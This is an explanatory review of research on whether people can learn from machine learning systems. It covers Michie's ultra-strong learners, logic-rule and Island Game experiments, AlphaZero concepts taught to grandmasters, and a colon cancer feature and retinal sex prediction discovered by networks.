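The idea of comparing taught people with people who saw only the data goes back to Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning. In 1988 he proposed the scale of weak, strong and ultra-strong learners described earlier. Only an ultra-strong learner has to improve people's performance. A machine's grade has little to do with how well it performs. *Learning to Play* (2026), for example, classes AlphaGo as weak, along with most modern machine learning.

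Ai, Muggleton and colleagues express the ultra-strong requirement as a difference:

E = C_ex − C

C is the average accuracy on new cases of people who studied the examples by themselves, and C_ex is the average accuracy of people who studied an explanation of what the machine learned from those examples. The explanation is beneficial if E is positive and harmful if it is negative.

Muggleton and colleagues describe their study as the first demonstration of an ultra-strong learner. They used Metagol, a program that learns rules in formal logic from a few examples. The rules defined when a reaction was "exothermic" in an invented branch of chemistry, and they had the same logical structure as "grandparent" in a family tree. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic and programming but did not know how such learning programs work.

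One group of 22 students saw the examples and were asked to write down the rule. Thirteen tried and one succeeded. The students then answered seven questions about new cases, read Metagol's rules, and answered seven more. The researchers excluded the successful student from the scores, and the other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers before reading the rules and 5.24 afterwards. A second group of 21 did an unrelated task for a similar length of time, then read the rules and took the test once. They averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

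The most informative comparison is between 1.76 and 4.33, because both groups were taking the test for the first time and practice cannot explain the gap. Leaving out the successful student, who got full marks, makes little difference, since including that score would raise 1.76 only to 2.0. Chance matters more, because five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers and a student who guessed those at random would average 2.5. The students who had only the examples scored lower than that, perhaps because some left questions unanswered or chose "don't know".

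The rules clearly helped, but the students already had the concept of a grandparent. The experiment showed that a machine's rules can help people see a pattern they have missed in unfamiliar material, but it did not test whether people can acquire a concept they lack altogether. The students also received an explicit rule, so they had much less to infer than someone who learns from a set of peaches or chess positions.

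Michie's standard also doesn't establish whether the person has learned the machine's concept. Suppose the sorter hears an explanation about stems, starts handling the fruit more carefully, and notices that heavier peaches keep better. If her accuracy then rises above the comparison group's, the program counts as an ultra-strong learner, even if she is judging by weight rather than stems. The packer has no reason to object, but her improvement doesn't help an auditor who wants to know how the program judges peaches.

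### When explanations make people worse

The disguised version of noughts and crosses is called the Island Game. Players take turns occupying territories. There are nine, spread over three islands, and each territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses, but players can no longer see them as lines.

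A program learned how to win from positions one, two or three moves from a win. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's pieces in a winning combination whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, the player makes a move that leaves her with two pairs and her opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so she completes the other. To win in three, she first creates one pair, and must be able to create two after the opponent blocks it.

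All participants learned what a pair was and answered 15 questions, five of each kind. They then practised on nine positions, choosing between two moves and finding out which was right. Half of the participants also saw explanations, in words and pictures, of why one move was right and the other wrong. Everyone then answered a second set of 15 questions. The main analysis covers 58 online participants whose first scores were near the average, with 29 in each group.

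The effect depended on the kind of position. For wins in two moves, people who saw explanations did better than those who didn't (p = 0.028). For wins in one move, the groups did not differ significantly. For wins in three, the two groups started out level, but the people who saw explanations got worse (p = 0.005).

The researchers explain this with what they call a *cognitive window*, which has two limits. An explanation will do harm if the rule is too complicated for the learner to take in, and it will fail to help if applying the rule takes at least as much mental effort as working out the answer directly. The rule for winning in one move is to look for a move that wins, which people would do anyway. The rule for two moves falls inside the window. The researchers think people learned only part of the rule for three moves. For instance, a player who remembers to create one pair but forgets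 what has to follow may create the wrong pair.

They measure how complicated a rule is by the number of possible rules of the same length. If a rule consists of n clauses, each clause follows one of m templates and has up to j conditions, and there are p building blocks to choose from, the number is

mⁿ p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is 4, and p and j are both 2, so each clause can take 32 forms. The rule for winning in two moves has two clauses, which gives about 1,000 possibilities, while the rule for three moves has seven clauses and about 34 billion possibilities. The researchers put the limit at two clauses for the online participants and at four for a group of students.

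The result shows that a correct explanation can make people worse at a task, at least for a while. The theory of why this happens is less secure. The researchers estimated the two limits from what participants in the same study wrote about their strategies, rather than predicting them in advance. The longest rule also went with the hardest positions, so it is hard to separate the effect of the explanation's length from that of the problem's difficulty. The student sample added little evidence because only nine students remained in the analysis, and only two of them had learned without explanations.

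The 2025 trial provides some further evidence that length matters. The language models' explanations were well structured but wordy, while the experts' were brief and focused on the rule for choosing a measurement. The three groups did not differ significantly across all 144 participants. Among the 56 who had done well on their first test problem, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than the examples-only group by about one standard deviation, while the language models' explanations gave no advantage. The researchers examined this and several other subgroups only as exploration, so a new experiment would have to confirm the result.

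### When the measures disagree

Researchers can check what a person has learned in several ways, which don't always give the same result. The most direct is *held-out agreement*, the share of cases not used in teaching on which the taught person and the machine give the same answer. If the machine is accurate, people who assume it judges as they do can score well without predicting any of its errors, so the tester needs a separate score for the cases the machine gets wrong. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the tester will need about 400 randomly chosen cases to find 20 errors.

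An average can hide differences between people too. If a group predicts 75% of a machine's answers when guessing would give 50%, everyone may have learned a little, or half may have learned the rule perfectly and half nothing. Baer and colleagues found something like the second pattern. They invented both the graphs and the AI that classified them, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge and the researchers knew exactly which part of each graph determined the answer. The 200 participants saw the graphs with some part highlighted as an explanation. The highlighting overlapped the part that mattered by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on which of four groups they were in. After 20 practice trials with feedback, they predicted the AI's answer in 20 more trials without feedback.

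Participants predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% accurate than when it was 100% accurate. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less accurate highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well. Even with completely accurate highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. A *faithful explanation*, one that reports what produces the machine's answers, therefore does not guarantee that a given person has understood it.

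One can also ask the person to state the rule. In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students four short programs, each defining a family relationship under a meaningless name. The students answered seven questions about each program and said what they thought it meant.

| Relationship | Students who named it correctly | Their average score out of 7 | Students who named it wrongly | Their average score out of 7 |
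|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.7 | 46 | 5.2 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.6 | 23 | 5.0 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.8 | 18 | 5.8 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.8 | 39 | 3.1 |

Students who named the relationship correctly scored higher each time, though the researchers note that answering the questions well may have helped them find the name. Most of those who named it wrong could still answer many of the questions. They had the program in front of them and could work through it line by line without grasping what it was for.

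In Baer and colleagues' experiment, too, some participants predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern. In the Island Game study, another 30 online participants explained some of their moves, especially ones they had got wrong or hesitated over. The half who had seen the program's explanations gave 37 descriptions for positions winnable in two moves. Only two of the descriptions were good, but players had still chosen the right move in 49% of the other 35 cases. A "good" description had to contain the elements of the program's own rule in the right order, so a player with a different winning strategy would have scored badly.

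A person who predicts well but describes the wrong rule may have learned the machine's concept without being able to put it into words. Or she may be following the rule she describes, which happened to fit the test. The tester can use her description to find out which. If the sorter says she goes by colour, the tester can give her red peaches with the wrong kind of skin and see how she sorts them.

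Asking people how well they think they understand is easier but less reliable. In Baer and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. People given misleading explanations could not tell from their confidence that they had misunderstood. In its review of earlier studies, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes people who form a general belief about the system from the explanation of a single decision. A simplified explanation can lead them to overestimate what they know.

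Ratings by other machines may be no better. In the 2025 trial, three language models rated the machine-written explanations as clearer and more educational than the templates researchers had written for earlier experiments. Some of those templates had helped people learn, but the machine-written explanations did not. The models had given higher ratings for depth and detail without lowering them for the effort of reading.

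The measure also has to match the kind of understanding that matters. *Counterfactual explanations* tell a person how a case would have to change for the AI to answer differently. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that give a single changed value with ones that give a range of values. Ranges improved people's understanding of the AI compared with no explanation, while single values had no significant effect. But when people had to mimic the AI's behaviour, the types of explanation did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that explanations may help people while they are looking at the AI's prediction but transfer poorly.

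### Judging a machine scientist by its students

Ross King's survey of August 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, applies Michie's standard to machines that make scientific discoveries. King sets out nine criteria for the Nobel Turing Challenge, an effort to build AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. One is the test mentioned earlier, of what scientists can newly do once the machine has taught them. As evidence, he asks for a controlled study of human performance. He also wants evaluators to test derivations, diagrams and simplified teaching versions separately, each with its intended audience.

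King adds that an explanation must be faithful to the evidence and reasoning behind the discovery, because a language model can produce a fluent account that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion. Even with a faithful explanation, a scientist might learn a different principle that gives the same predictions for every experiment so far. A separating case would then be an experiment for which the two principles predict different outcomes. The scientist's prediction would show which principle they were using, and the outcome would be evidence about which one was true. King recommends the same approach when several AI systems disagree about a scientific question, which means finding where their assumptions differ and choosing an experiment that can distinguish between them.

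## How were AlphaZero's chess concepts found and taught to grandmasters?

The chemistry students in Muggleton and colleagues' experiment learned a rule that fits on a few lines, but in the AlphaZero study nobody knew in advance what would be taught. Schut and colleagues had to search AlphaZero's network for concepts, work out which were worth teaching, and find chess positions to teach them with. Their students were four of the world's best grandmasters, who had little left to learn from other people.

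### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search*. The network takes in a chess position and produces a *policy*, which gives each possible move a probability, and a *value*, which estimates how well the game will turn out. The search then tries out moves and replies, focusing on lines that the policy favours or that have looked good so far. AlphaZero plays the first move of the line that comes out best. The search also records lines that it examined and rejected, which the researchers used to identify what distinguished the chosen line.

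The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero seemed to have learned something late in its training. To find these, they took two versions of the program, one 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess. At that gap, the stronger side should score about 61% of the available points. They then searched AlphaZero's games for positions where the two versions' networks chose different moves.

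In one example position, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. Most chess players would continue by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to recover, but Schut and colleagues say it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

### Searching for a concept vector

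AlphaZero might choose one line over another because it builds up something useful, such as more active pieces, or because it prevents something harmful, such as the loss of a piece. If the two lines are about equally good, the choice is arbitrary and there is nothing to learn from it, so the researchers left out pairs of lines that the search had rated about the same.

For the remaining pairs, they recorded the network's activations in one layer at each step of both lines. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ the activations at step t of a rejected line that branches off at step j. The researchers looked for the vector v that solves this problem:

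minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t ≤ T and every j ≤ J

A position's score on the candidate concept is v · z, the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in v. The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected lines at every step up to the last, T. If the plan works by preventing something, the chosen line must instead score no higher than the rejected lines. If the concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, the constraints cover every second step.

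Schut and colleagues require a concept to be minimal, so they minimise ‖v‖₁. This is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small sets most of those numbers to zero, so v depends on few activations.

Suppose a layer had only three activations. At the first step, the chosen line gives (3, 2, 1) and the rejected line gives (2, 2, 2). At the second step, they give (4, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) uses only the first activation and scores the chosen line higher at both steps, by 3 to 2 and then 4 to 3. The vector (2, 1, 0) also scores the chosen line higher both times, but its numbers add up to 3 instead of 1, so the method selects (1, 0, 0). A vector of zeros would have an even smaller sum and would satisfy the constraints as printed, because it gives every position a score of zero. A working version of the method therefore has to require some gap between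 the scores.

The researchers compared each chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off from it at different points. The last branch usually came five steps before the end, to give the lines room to diverge. The extra comparisons rule out more vectors and make it less likely that v picks up noise or mixes several ideas. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, relates the method to work on language models in which researchers used similar contrasts to find directions that correlate with whether a statement is true.

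Finding a vector that fits one position proves little, because some vector will fit almost any pair of lines. One of the layers Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations, so v has that many numbers to adjust and far fewer constraints to meet. They therefore expected many of their candidates to be familiar ideas or to apply to only one position.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered, once for grandmasters' games and once for AlphaZero's own. In layer 19, the human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269, about 5% more. In layer 23, in the part of the network that produces the policy, the counts were 6,544 and 6,771. The raw positions covered nearly the same number of directions, 730 for the human games and 728 for AlphaZero's. The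 researchers treated these counts as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, and searched layers 19 and 23. But an extra direction might only reflect an unusual arrangement of pieces, so the counts are more useful for choosing layers than as evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack.

### Testing teachability on another network

The researchers also used each concept vector v to find more examples of its concept. They ran AlphaZero's search on new positions and kept those where the chosen line scored higher along v than a rejected line at every step. These positions became prototypes of the concept. If v represents a real concept, studying some of its prototypes should help a learner with the others.

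The first student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. It had to have learned chess but not the concept, so for each concept the researchers looked for the latest saved version whose best move matched that of the teacher, the fully trained network, in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set. On the training set, they adjusted the student's network to bring its move probabilities closer to the teacher's. On the test set, they measured *teachability* by counting how often the student's top move now matched the teacher's.

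To test whether students improved only because they were learning from a stronger player, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. The students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on that concept. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

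This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the student start with less than 20% agreement. A concept that earlier versions of AlphaZero already handled well could not pass, however useful it was.

The students trained on prototypes also did better on *random* positions than the students trained on random positions, perhaps because the prototypes were harder or more instructive than ordinary positions. Part of their improvement was therefore in chess generally, which makes it less certain that they had learned one particular concept. The same doubt applies to the grandmasters.

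An earlier version of AlphaZero is only a rough stand-in for a human learner. It has the same design as the version teaching it and learns through small adjustments to its network, whereas a grandmaster looks at a few examples and tries to work out the idea behind them. Testing concepts on it can filter out those that don't help even a closely related program. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know beforehand which of the remaining concepts people can learn, which is partly why they tried many concepts on the grandmasters instead of testing a few thoroughly.

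### Testing novelty

The second filter was meant to remove concepts that people already had. The researchers reduced the activations from human games to a set of basic directions, and did the same with the activations from AlphaZero's games. They then reconstructed each concept vector as closely as they could from k of the human directions, and separately from k of AlphaZero's. The *novelty score* is the difference between the two errors:

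novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

If the human reconstruction misses the vector by 0.5 and the AlphaZero reconstruction by 0.3, the score is 0.2. A positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. Both reconstructions use the same number of directions, so AlphaZero's games can't score better only because they cover more directions in total. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried.

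The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

A high score is weak evidence that an idea is new to people. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, which trained on games like AlphaZero's and may represent them in more detail than human games. A grandmaster may also know an idea that rarely appears in the games the researchers sampled. Schut and colleagues accept that a high-scoring concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage. They think it can still count as new if AlphaZero uses it in positions where people would not think of it.

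### Teaching the grandmasters

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, the four students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues report the scores and comments anonymously.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first stage, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. A random draw decided which puzzles went in the first stage and which in the third. The players saw no names or descriptions of the concepts, and no labels showing which puzzles belonged together. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in the second stage.

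An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. All four players did better after the lesson.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

The counts come from the 2025 paper, and the gains here are calculated from them. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), gave only percentages, and the 2025 paper does not describe any new group of participants. The percentages match the counts except for the fourth player, who went from 38% to 44% in the earlier version. A score of 44% implies 7 correct answers out of 16, but the 2025 paper counts 7 out of 15, which is 47%. That paper still lists the player's gain as 6 points, although its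 counts give 9. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

The overall rise in correct answers, from 25% to 47%, is large but uncertain. If we treat every puzzle as independent, the 95% range for the true gain is about 4 to 40 percentage points. But puzzles solved by the same person aren't really independent, and if we instead treat each of the four players' gains as one data point, the range is about 1 to 45 points. Nearly half of the additional correct answers came from the first player. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, which could plausibly be luck.

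Schut and colleagues also analyse the results by concept. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. Even if the gains were as similar across concepts as the 8–3–2 split allows, the standard error would be about 0.32. In that best case, the average gain would still be statistically significant by the usual standard, but plausible values would range from about 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles.

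### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one of the puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster chose the square e3, which is a natural choice because it brings a new piece into play and helps control the centre.

AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5 (written 9.Bg5), which provokes Black into pushing a pawn from h7 to h6 to drive the bishop away. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. White appears to have gained nothing, since the only difference from moving the bishop straight to e3 is that Black's pawn is now on h6.

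The pawn makes a difference a few moves later, when AlphaZero lets Black take its queen in return for a knight and a bishop. White comes out ahead because the pawn's move has left Black's king exposed, even though a queen is usually counted as 9 points and the two pieces together as 6. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn close to its own king. The sacrifice opens the board at a moment that suits White, even though players normally try to keep pawns in front of the king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, but after seeing AlphaZero's lines, explained the purpose of the queen move clearly and called the pawn push "not natural".

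Strong players know that provoking a weakness or giving up material can be useful. Schut and colleagues say the combination of these ideas in these positions surprised the grandmaster. They describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrain the other side. This description is their own interpretation, and they accept that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common for AlphaZero.

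To learn more about this concept, the researchers built a graph that links AlphaZero's concept vectors to concepts with human names. The graph links the concept to gaining space on White's side of the board and to recapturing material. These links make sense for both puzzles, but they would also fit many other chess plans.

The 2023 version also discusses a concept that the player did not learn. AlphaZero's moves for this concept included pawn advances on opposite sides of the board, to g4 and then to a4. Pawns can't move backwards, so the player has to judge whether the position justifies committing to each advance.

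We can't be sure that the player learned the first concept and failed to learn the second, because four puzzles before the lessons and four after are too few to show which concepts people can learn. Suppose the lessons had no effect and every player had a 25% chance of solving any puzzle. Players would still get none of the first four right and then at least two of the next four on about 8% of concepts. If the lessons instead doubled everyone's chance to 50%, players would still fail to improve on about a third of the concepts through bad luck.

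### Whether the lesson caused the improvement

The players solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, so the second set may have been easier. Schut and colleagues list differences in difficulty among the factors that could have affected the scores. The puzzles were drawn at random, so nothing systematic made the later ones easier, but with 12 puzzles in each set, they could well have been easier by chance.

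Rotating puzzle sets between conditions can keep an unusually easy set from favoring one condition. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), participants solved ten puzzles without guidance, ten with guidance from a book, and ten with guidance written by a language model. The researchers rotated the sets, so some participants solved a puzzle with help and others solved the same puzzle without it. But the guidance stayed on the screen while people played, so the experiment didn't test what they had learned.

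The AlphaZero study apparently had no comparison group that went without the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from spending more time on the later puzzles. Such a group is hard to find when the participants must be world champions, but the same players could have served as their own comparison if each had studied AlphaZero's solutions for half of the concepts and taken the tests for all of them.

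It would also help to know whether any plausible-looking lesson has the same effect. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) tests this with *placebic* explanations, which look like explanations but give the learner no useful information. Participants were taught two basic chess tactics, the fork and the pin. One group saw recommended moves with useful explanations, another saw them with placebic ones, and a third saw them with none. For the grandmasters, a comparable placebo might be AlphaZero's lines from positions unrelated to the concepts on the test.

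Schut and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They included only top grandmasters because they suspected that only players at the limit of human knowledge could learn ideas beyond it. Including weaker players would make controlled comparisons much easier, but they expect that those players might need to be taught differently.

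### Whether the players learned a concept

Even if the lesson caused the gain, the players may have learned something other than AlphaZero's concepts. Their answers were scored on whether the first move matched AlphaZero's, which is an imperfect measure of understanding. A player might choose that move for a different reason, or understand the plan but begin it with another move. The grandmasters wrote down their thinking for each puzzle, which could help to distinguish these cases, but the published paper gives only selected comments and doesn't report how many correct moves came with the right idea.

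The scoring also assumes that AlphaZero's move is the only correct one. According to the 2023 version, one grandmaster disagreed with AlphaZero's choice. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so it is more likely to be right. But AlphaZero's best move may not be best for a human player, who has to find the moves that follow. Someone who moves the bishop to g5 and then overlooks the queen sacrifice will benefit less from the idea. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that, for this reason, the evaluations of chess programs often have limited practical value for people.

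*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies the same problem in an experiment with 20 players recruited through chess clubs, comparing advice that assumes perfect play afterwards with advice that allows for how people are likely to continue. The problem is less serious for world champions, who can follow a program's plans much further than club players can. It is reasonable to score people against AlphaZero when testing whether they have learned its concepts, but those scores can't show that the lessons made anyone a better chess player.

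*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers another explanation for the grandmasters' mistakes. It suggests that strong players often notice a familiar idea in the position but reject it because they miss a crucial move later in the line. In the bishop puzzle, a player may well think of provoking the pawn but fail to see that the queen sacrifice works. The grandmaster would then know the concept but be worse than AlphaZero at calculation.

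This could explain many of the wrong answers before the lesson. It less obviously explains an improvement afterwards, since studying a dozen solutions won't make a world champion much better at calculating. The lesson might help players decide which moves to examine, for instance by leading them to spend another minute on a queen sacrifice before dismissing it. Whether that counts as learning AlphaZero's concept depends on how specific the new habit is.

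The players may have learned only a very general lesson. The researchers had chosen positions that two versions of AlphaZero played differently, and many of the solutions went against ordinary chess principles. A player who had just seen a dozen of them could reasonably conclude that the natural move was probably wrong. This alone might raise the player's score on the next set, without any learning of particular concepts. The players remarked that the moves were "something new" or unnatural, but those remarks are as consistent with this explanation as with the players having learned the concepts.

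Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility, which they call priming, and reply that top players look for unexpected ideas all the time, so it should affect them less than it would weaker players. The reply has some merit, but these players had never seen puzzles chosen by this method, and one of them got all of the first 12 wrong. Learning that natural moves kept failing would help even a world champion.

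An experiment could separate the two explanations by mixing in positions where AlphaZero plays the natural move. Players who had only learned to expect surprises would do worse on these. Another experiment could teach players one concept and test them on a different one. If they improved as much on the untaught concept, they would have learned something more general. In a similar test, the student networks did improve on positions unrelated to the concept they had studied.

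A concept vector may also capture something narrower than a person would call a concept. Lomasov and colleagues examined this using known human concepts in a different chess program. They adapted the sparse-vector method to find six concepts, such as control of the centre and a knight on a secure advanced square, using positions from ordinary chess. They then tested the vectors on Chess960, a version of the game that shuffles the pieces' starting places so that memorised openings are no use. Experts had labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The vectors' accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. For the secure knight, it fell from 84% to 72%.

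Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the program relies on memorised patterns. The Chess960 positions may instead be harder to classify, since vectors fitted to Chess960 alone also did poorly, though these were fitted to few examples. In either case, the vectors did much better than chance in unfamiliar positions. A similar test of AlphaZero's own concepts would be informative, because a grandmaster who has grasped an idea should also be able to use it in games that begin from a shuffled starting position.

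*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) scores an explanation of a program's move by whether its ideas also distinguish good positions from bad ones in continuations the explainer hasn't seen. In this test, explanations from eight language models often relied on surface features of the position. The score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the program's own reasoning, but it could help check descriptions such as Schut and colleagues' account of the bishop concept, which are otherwise hard to prove wrong.

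Other researchers can repeat only part of the AlphaZero experiment. The code and games are proprietary, and the players' individual answers are confidential. But Schut and colleagues have published every puzzle they gave the grandmasters. Anyone with access to strong players could give them the puzzles used before and after the lesson, leave out the lesson, and see how much they improve without it.

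## Have people learned from machines in medicine, Go and other fields?

The grandmasters had to work out AlphaZero's concepts from chess positions without any description. In two medical studies, people first examined what a network had picked out and put it into words. Doctors then learned to see it themselves and took their final tests without the network's help.

### Fat beside a tumour

Pathologists examine slices of a colon tumour under a microscope to judge how dangerous it is, which helps doctors decide whether the patient needs chemotherapy after surgery. Patients whose tumours are at the same stage can have very different outcomes. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to estimate a patient's risk of dying from the disease. They gave it slides and outcomes from 3,652 cases without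 specifying which tissue features to use. About 70% of the time, the network assigned a higher risk to a patient who died of the disease within five years than to one who did not.

The signs doctors already use, such as how far the tumour has spread and how abnormal its cells look, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's risk scores. To find out what else mattered, the researchers sorted small patches of tissue into 200 clusters, using a second network that measures how alike two images look. The amounts of each cluster in a patient's slides together explained 73% to 80% of the variation, and ten of the clusters alone explained about 60%.

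Three pathologists then described typical patches from those ten clusters. The cluster most strongly linked to high risk showed small clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, and the researchers called it the *tumour adipose feature*. The amount of this feature alone predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole network did. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 66% of the time in one set of cases and 68% in another, compared with 70% and 69% for the network.

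These results show that the feature closely tracks the first network's scores and that people can recognise it. They don't prove that the first network computes anything like "tumour cells next to fat", because the clusters came from the second network. Annotators who had to say whether a patch belonged to the cluster were right 87.0% to 95.5% of the time. Few studies of experts include such a test of whether people agree with the machine's own grouping on held-out examples. The published test set has 100 patches from the cluster and 100 others. If few of the others contained much fat, someone who looked only for fat would also have scored well.

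Two pathologists in Italy, with 8 and 12 years of experience, later looked for the feature with an ordinary microscope (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023, *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*). To prepare, they studied and discussed example patches, looked at the feature at several magnifications, and practised together on archived cases. They then worked separately through the slides of 258 patients without knowing the patients' outcomes. For each patient, they graded the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

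The two pathologists gave the same grade 72% of the time. In 90% of cases they agreed on whether the feature was widespread, with a kappa of 0.69. For comparison, the kappa for spotting tumour cells in blood and lymph vessels, an established warning sign, has been as low as 0.23 to 0.28 on standard slides.

The grades also predicted survival. Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). After allowing for the stage of the cancer, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it, with a 95% range of 1.23 to 2.85. Patients who had the feature in only one or a few places did no worse than those without it.

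Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) calls this the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The two pathologists, who were also authors of the study, learned to recognise something that predicts death. But the 90% figure measures their agreement with each other, and because they trained together, they could have shared a misunderstanding. Comparing their grades with a program's measurement of the feature on the same slides would show whether they had learned the machine's version of it.

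### Whether the pathologists learned a narrower concept

There is some evidence that the machine's version is broader. At about the same time, a group of pathologists in Germany independently noticed that colon cancers were more dangerous when tumour cells touched fat cells, with no other tissue or inflammation in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the machine's patches showed this direct contact. The 25 most typical patches all did, but only 16 of 25 patches drawn at random from the cluster did. In many of the remaining patches, a strip of other tissue separated the tumour from the fat. A few had no tumour cells near the fat, only inflammation or nerve tissue that resembled tumour cells.

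A person who learns only from prototypes, the most typical patches, could reasonably conclude that the tumour has to touch the fat. Six of the seven supplementary examples that guided the Italian pathologists showed direct contact, so the pathologists may have learned a concept closer to the German one than to the machine's cluster, although they also studied patches from the original research.

If they did, their grades may have become more useful. Reitsam and colleagues examined 138 cancers without direct contact and found the machine's feature in about a third of them. Those patients did not have significantly worse outcomes than the rest. With only about 45 such patients, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference, but the result suggests that most of the risk may come from direct contact. If so, a doctor can ignore patches that the network merely treats as similar, though someone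 auditing the network would need the broader concept.

The German group's work also complicates the claim that the machine taught doctors something new. The feature was probably new to the pathologists who learned it, but other people were finding much the same thing without the network. A later meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pools the studies of direct contact and supports its link with poor outcomes, though all of those studies were retrospective. Because the feature was also found independently, it is more likely to be biologically real but less likely to have stayed in M − H for long.

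Naming a cluster can also make it seem more uniform than it is. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* describes a similar cluster, of fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells, that helped a network predict whether the cancer had spread. According to the paper, such a cluster may mix several visual patterns, in which case no precise definition would fit every patch.

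### Men's and women's retinas

Ophthalmologists can't normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but neural networks can. One network, described in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, learned from 84,743 photographs. Given a man's retina and a woman's, it would rate the man's as more likely to be male 93% of the time. Clinicians knew of no visible differences that could explain this.

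Telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina has little medical use, but it is a convenient test of whether doctors can learn from a network, because they start out knowing nothing about the subject. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on about 3,300 photographs. They mapped the regions that influenced its output and had a program alter photographs until the network classified them more strongly as male or female. The altered male retinas tended to gain thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

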